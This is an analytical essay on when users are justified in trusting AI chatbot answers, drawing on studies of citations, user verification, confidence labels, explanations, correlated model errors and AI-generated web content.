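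A person's reputation usually covers a particular field, so we trust a doctor about rashes but not necessarily about bridges. A chatbot has one name for everything it answers, so users can learn little from that name about how well it answers questions on a narrow subject, such as small-town bridges. They can instead consider the reputation of the sources it cites, but this helps only if those sources support the answer.

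The presence of citations is now almost useless as a sign that an AI answer is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots asked to cite their sources gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers, and those that did so more often were not consistently more accurate. If nearly all answers have links, whether right or wrong, a link barely changes the odds that an answer is right.

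Users have two better cues, inconsistency and their own knowledge. An answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies inconsistencies in a model's explanation as a sign of unreliability that affects how far users rely on it. To evaluate false trust, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. When shown only the answer, people who said they already knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

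### How often users check

A user who can't judge an answer by reading it can check it against other sources. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided.

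One statement in the survey is close to the anti-reductionist rule: "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise." The average response was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Over 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate, but the experiments suggest that this confidence is too high.

Records of what people do look less reassuring than what they say. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with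 an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Someone who doesn't click may still doubt the summary, and many searches aren't worth checking. Chapekis and colleagues also counted only clicks on the first three sources. Chatbot users say they click through to links far more often, but this is self-reported.

People seem to open few sources even when checking is their task. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions didn't mention the references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but held the pointer over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still satisfied with most of the systems. The study is too small to give exact figures, but its results are consistent with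 the browsing records.

Getting an answer from AI may also make people less likely to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

### Wording, labels and warnings

Developers could help users by making a model's wording match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by selecting cases in which the wording already matched. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the effect wasn't only to make them more suspicious.

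But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The researchers had told them to use their own knowledge along with the model's response, and few knew enough to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when a person can find a better one or can leave the question open.

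Warren and colleagues found that people disagree about what a confidence number or label means. In their interviews, some people took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

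Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, and some were labelled as high or low confidence. The labels slightly changed what people thought of the answer at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. The study shows that people respond to confidence labels, but it does not show that the labels help them find errors.

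Some systems highlight the passages where a model's confidence is lowest. In Li and Aral's experiment, this lowered trust by 0.16 points, and trust also fell when the system highlighted high-confidence passages as well. Li and Aral measured average trust, so their result doesn't show whether highlighting helped people find errors. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. They also cite a study in which colouring text by how factual it was made answers easier to check and raised trust. The effect of highlighting may depend on how well the marked passages match the actual errors.

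General warnings have done little to help users tell good AI answers from bad ones. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Jessica Bo and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, tested several ways to reduce overreliance on language models. These reduced how much bad advice people followed, but did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

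### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help a user find the mistake in an answer, or it could persuade her that the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested both possibilities by showing different kinds of explanation to five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
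|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing people arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because showing the model's full reasoning widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers just as much. Full reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while arguments on both sides also led them to accept fewer wrong ones, which is better if a false belief would do a lot of harm. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

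People also misjudged which explanations helped them. They most often called the one-sided argument helpful, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from an American law school entrance test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw its explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At least 72% of the answers they accepted were therefore right, compared with 60% if they had accepted everything. This is one of the better results, perhaps because a careful reader can check each step of an argument without specialist knowledge.

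An explanation seems less useful when the answer depends on a document that the user hasn't read. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people checked AI answers using the full document, passages picked out by a search tool, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster than the full document without lowering quality. The AI explanation also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

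Sources also did better than explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. This is consistent with Li and Aral's study, which added a bad link to unchanged text. A source can help users who read it, but if they never open the link, it only makes the answer look better supported. Showing the relevant passage next to the answer therefore seems more promising than adding links, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred it because it takes less effort.

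### Whether watching for errors earns a right to trust

Goldberg requires a hearer only to watch for reasons for doubt, not to search for them. This suits conversations in which speakers often hesitate or act oddly when they are wrong. A chatbot usually gives a wrong date without either sign, and a broken link looks like any other until someone clicks on it. A user can therefore be fully alert in Goldberg's sense and still miss most of the errors.

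One reply, modelled on Grodniewicz's defence of default trust between people, is that monitoring works across all users rather than in each conversation. Even if users open a cited source in only 1% of visits, that is a very large number of checks, and developers care about their reputations. But a model may give different answers to the same question, so a user who catches a mistake about one bridge does little to help the next user, who asks about another. The checks also concentrate on subjects that many people ask about, where models are already most reliable.

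Adam Carter's optimism about trusting ChatGPT is therefore justified for some users but not others. A person who knows the subject, or who can follow the argument, may filter answers well enough to gain reliable beliefs from a mediocre model. For a person who knows nothing about the subject, Herbert's objection to monitoring applies, and almost all of her reliability comes from the model. The filter measured in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* raises the accuracy of her beliefs to only 98.3% if the model is right 98% of the time, and to 73% if it is right 70% of the time.

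For vigilance to give users a right to trust AI on unfamiliar subjects, they would therefore need more than alertness. They would also need either evidence that the model is reliable on such questions or a check that goes beyond the answer itself. This requirement is close to Fricker's, at least when a mistake would matter. The visitor who reads that the bridge opened in 1931 has no memory of a ferry to compare it with, so she would learn almost nothing about whether the sentence is true from reading it carefully.

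## What happens to a claim on its way from web page to user

A tourist who asks a model when a bridge opened needs the page to be right and the model to report it correctly. Suppose such pages are right 90% of the time, and the model faithfully reports what a page says 95% of the time, whether or not the page is right. The tourist gets a true and faithful report 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 95 faithfully repeat a wrong page, 45 misreport a right page and 5 misreport a wrong one.

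The chain is often longer than this. The hotel may have copied its date from a leaflet, whose author may have copied it from a guidebook. If a guidebook is right 90% of the time and five people or programs pass on its date, each copying it correctly 95% of the time, the date is right and reaches the user unchanged only about 70% of the time.

### When the simple product misleads

Multiplying the two rates treats every departure from the page as a mistake. But a model may know that the page is wrong, or find a better one. Let *a* be the probability that the page is right, *s* the probability of a right answer if the page is right, and *c* the probability of a right answer if the page is wrong. Then:

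P(answer is right) = *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*

With *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0, this gives 85.5% again. If the model corrects half of the wrong pages, the result is 90.5%, slightly above the pages' own 90%. The model has to correct 45% of the wrong pages to make up for the right ones it misreports. But a model that often relies on its memory instead of the page will also contradict some pages that are right, which lowers *s*.

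*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how far off the product can be. The researchers collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. A language model compared the pages with known answers and judged 52% of the pages correct. Yet a small model, GPT-5-nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly using the top-ranked pages. It could compare several pages, and it may have already known some of the answers. The gap may also be partly artificial, if the judge marked pages incorrect just because they didn't contain the answer.

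The product can also be too optimistic for some questions. A model that reports simple pages almost perfectly may misreport a page that gives one date for the old bridge and another for its replacement. If such pages are also wrong more often, the averages hide a group of questions on which both the pages and the model's reports of them are less reliable. Measuring how often the final answers are right on questions of the same kind is therefore better than multiplying two averages.

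### What one answer leaves out

The sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" doesn't show whether the date came from a town archive or a hotel, whether the three pages with that date had separate sources or the same leaflet, or whether a fourth page gave 1950.

Losing the source of a claim matters most when the source has something to gain from it. Suppose the page about the herbal sleep remedy has a button for buying it. If a model repeats the page's claim without mentioning the button, the user doesn't learn of a reason to doubt the claim. On a simple anti-reductionist view, she then has a better right to believe it because she knows less about it. An anti-reductionist can avoid this result by also counting the model's reasons for doubt, but then the user's right to believe the claim depends on how vigilant the model was.

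Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate what a user loses when she sees only the majority's answer. Their mathematics applies to any independent sources, including web pages. Suppose 14 pages each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority is right 93.8% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. But the odds that a particular majority is right are (0.7/0.3)*ᵐ*, where *m* is its lead in votes, so a user who sees the votes can judge how reliable the answer is better than one who knows only the average.

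| How the 14 pages split | How often this happens | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7–7 | 6% | No majority |
| 8–6 | 15% | 84.5% |
| 9–5 | 20% | 96.7% |
| 10–4 | 23% | 99.4% |
| 11–3 or wider | 36% | 99.9% or more |

Showing every disagreement, however, might lead users to distrust answers that are very probably right, because with 14 such pages, at least two will disagree with the rest about 95% of the time. Telling users how large the minority is would help more than just warning them that sources disagree. These probabilities also assume that the pages are independent.

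The user doesn't see how the system chose its pages either. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model on 11,500 queries, and found that the sources they retrieved for the same query overlapped by less than 20% on average. Ordinary search was more likely to find popular sites and those of governments and universities. Two users who put the same question to different systems may therefore get answers based on mostly different pages without knowing it.

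### What citations restore

A citation points the user to the page the model gives as its source for a claim. If she opens the page and it supports the answer, she can see who wrote it, what they might gain and whether they cite a source of their own. This restores much of what she needs to judge the source.

Links to pages that support an answer don't tell the user how many independent origins a claim has, since all the pages may have copied the same leaflet. They also don't show her which pages disagreed, or why the model relied on some more than others.

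Adding more links to an AI answer may not help users much. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. ChatGPT cited nearly 15 sources per answer on average, and the other three cited seven or eight. Few people will open 15 pages, and fewer will trace each one to its origin. It would be more useful to tell users briefly that, for example, all the pages seem to repeat one leaflet, or that a town archive gives a different date.

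### Mistakes that many users share

Ten people who ask the same model for the bridge's date may well all get the same wrong answer, which probably wouldn't happen if each of them checked a different book. If one of them then asks another to confirm the date, their agreement adds no evidence, even though neither copied the other and both may sincerely say they looked it up.

Checking an answer with a different model from the same company may not help much. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that related models often made up facts in answer to the same questions. The overlap was 62% for two Claude models and 67% for two Grok models.

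There is little direct evidence about how far such mistakes spread to users. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for some on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but only about as much as expected from people learning the truth. This is weak evidence that users are safe, because Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, they had had ChatGPT for only a few months, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

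### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can learn the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they agreed more often when they were wrong, so checking one against another is less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

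Shared text is one of several possible causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes. People may also have made some of the errors first. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT resembled those of language models, though he could compare them on only five broad subjects.

He also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, but the models probably share fewer mistakes than this suggests. If three forecasters all sensibly give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens.

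Taking a majority vote among AI models is much less useful when the models make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models were right about 75% of the time on average. If they had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The majority vote was actually right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

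Someone who checks one model's answer with another needs to know how often both will accept the same falsehood. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is:

P(both accept a false claim) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These figures come from classifiers that judged claims from the models' internal activity. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36. In the study, choosing a model from another family made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim. With one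 type of classifier, the rate was 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another, it was 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. Both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same falsehood. In the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't catch models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as two models with the same wrong date for a bridge would.

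Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right, especially on problems with a definite solution. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and only 6 of 198 hard science questions. In one of those six, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 mathematics problems out of 330 that all 67 models in a larger group got wrong. Those models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a user who compared them would at least have seen that they disagreed.

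Combining models works better when there are records of their past performance. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used 160 forecasting questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts beat those of each individual model. This favours the local reductionist, because knowledge of past performance made the combination useful. Ordinary users comparing two chatbots rarely have such records.

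### AI text that returns to the web

Suppose a model wrongly says that a town's bridge opened in 1931, and repeats the error when a café owner asks it to write a web page about the town's history. The next model to search for the date finds the café's page and treats it as a new source. The page then seems to confirm the error it came from, even though nobody lied or copied a website.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The least linked sites are also the most likely to mention a small town's bridge. The share of pages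 with facts supplied by AI is probably lower, because some site owners may use AI only to tidy their grammar.

AI search tools cite AI-generated pages. Of the cited sources that Allaham and Diakopoulos could read, they classified about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. This is probably an underestimate, because their detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news.

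AI-written pages can be accurate. Yu and colleagues simulated a web in which content farms use AI to combine existing pages into new articles. For each question, they gradually added 20 such articles to the ten original pages. By the end, the AI-written articles made up two-thirds of the pages but about 80% of the top ten search results. Answer accuracy stayed at about 68% to 70% because the AI-written articles were correct more often than the originals.

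Accuracy therefore did not reveal that the evidence had become much less varied. The 30 pages came from at most ten origins. A model that counted them as 30 independent reports would be far too confident. If several articles had drawn on the same incorrect page, the model would find the same error repeated in different words.

Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading articles. When these made up at least half of the pages, they filled 19% to 24% of the top results from a traditional search method based on matching words. A language model that ranked the pages excluded almost all of the misleading articles. Models can keep out some bad AI text, but an accurate-looking article that repeats somebody else's mistake is harder to recognise.

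### Whether someone else can be vigilant for the user

Few users will trace a date through a chain of copied and rewritten pages, so perhaps they should let others do it. Goldberg's work on relying on other people supports this. He argues that when a hearer relies on a speaker, the speaker's thinking helps produce her belief, so the belief's reliability depends on the speaker's thinking as well as her own. In his account of childhood testimony, adults can act for children by monitoring what they hear.

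He also discusses environments that people have arranged so that others can form beliefs with less checking. In a pharmacy, for example, the customer believes the dose on the label without testing the tablets, because manufacturers, inspectors and pharmacists have already done most of the checking. On this view, vigilance is still necessary, but the believer doesn't have to do all of it.

A group at Google sets out what AI systems would need to deserve this kind of reliance. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an epistemic agent by what it does, as a system that pursues knowledge without constant human direction and affects what other people know. This avoids the question of whether it has beliefs. They ask for three properties:

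- **Competence.** The system should perform well in the field in question, distinguish established facts from inference and speculation, and judge how reliable its sources are. It should also keep its knowledge up to date.
- **Falsifiability.** The system should explain how it reached a conclusion in a form that others can check. It should say how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would show the conclusion to be wrong.
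- **Good intellectual conduct.** The system should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

A model that met these requirements might answer that one blogger gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, that two other pages seem to have copied him, and that the council's minutes would settle the matter. This answer includes most of what an ordinary one leaves out.

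Marchal and colleagues also want a "provenance chain", a technical record of who or what produced each piece of content and with which tools. AI systems would log their queries to one another and the sources they used. This could show that the café's page came from a model, so that a later model would not count it as a fresh source. The record would have to cover facts as well as text, because the café owner could take the date from the model and write the page herself.

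The paper doesn't test these proposals. It acknowledges that provenance records could threaten privacy, that a model's explanation doesn't always show how the model reached its answer, and that users may ignore a long explanation or trust an answer more just because it comes with one.

The obvious objection is that the user would still be trusting the model by default, because she would be relying on its checking instead of doing her own. If she can't tell whether a date is right, she probably can't tell whether the model traced its sources properly either.

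Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, adds that delegating to a model has a downside even when the model is reliable. He distinguishes beliefs whose grounds a person understands from beliefs that merely came from a reliable source. People who accept reliable answers without understanding the grounds for them have only the second kind, and if enough people do this, fewer will be able to notice when the source goes wrong.

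One reply is that a user who can't inspect every page can rely on tests of the model she delegates to. Independent testers can measure how often it accepts true and false claims, detects copied pages and reports disagreements. If she knows the results, she has evidence that the model's vigilance works on questions like hers. A local reductionist could accept that evidence, just as a customer without a chemistry degree can rely on a pharmacy. Hila's own standard also lets a person who can't judge a claim judge the reliability of its source instead.

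This reply works only if the checking is good and somebody keeps testing it. In the experiments on conflicting sources, many of the models failed to use information they already had about which source was better, so telling users that such a model has checked its sources would protect them little. The checkers also need to make different mistakes from the model they check. If one language model writes the answer, a second verifies it and a third grades the second, all three may accept a wrong date that they learned from the same text. A person who checks the date in the town archive is a much better safeguard.

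Marchal and colleagues call for schools to teach people to question AI answers, so they aren't proposing that users stop checking altogether. They also call for public support for librarians, journalists and other people who check facts, and suggest protected collections of human-vetted knowledge to serve as reference points. Somebody still has to find errors that the models share, and users who know a subject are well placed to do it. But a visitor who knows nothing about the town can reasonably leave that work to others if she has evidence that they are doing it well. Without that evidence, the objection is right, and she is trusting the model by default.
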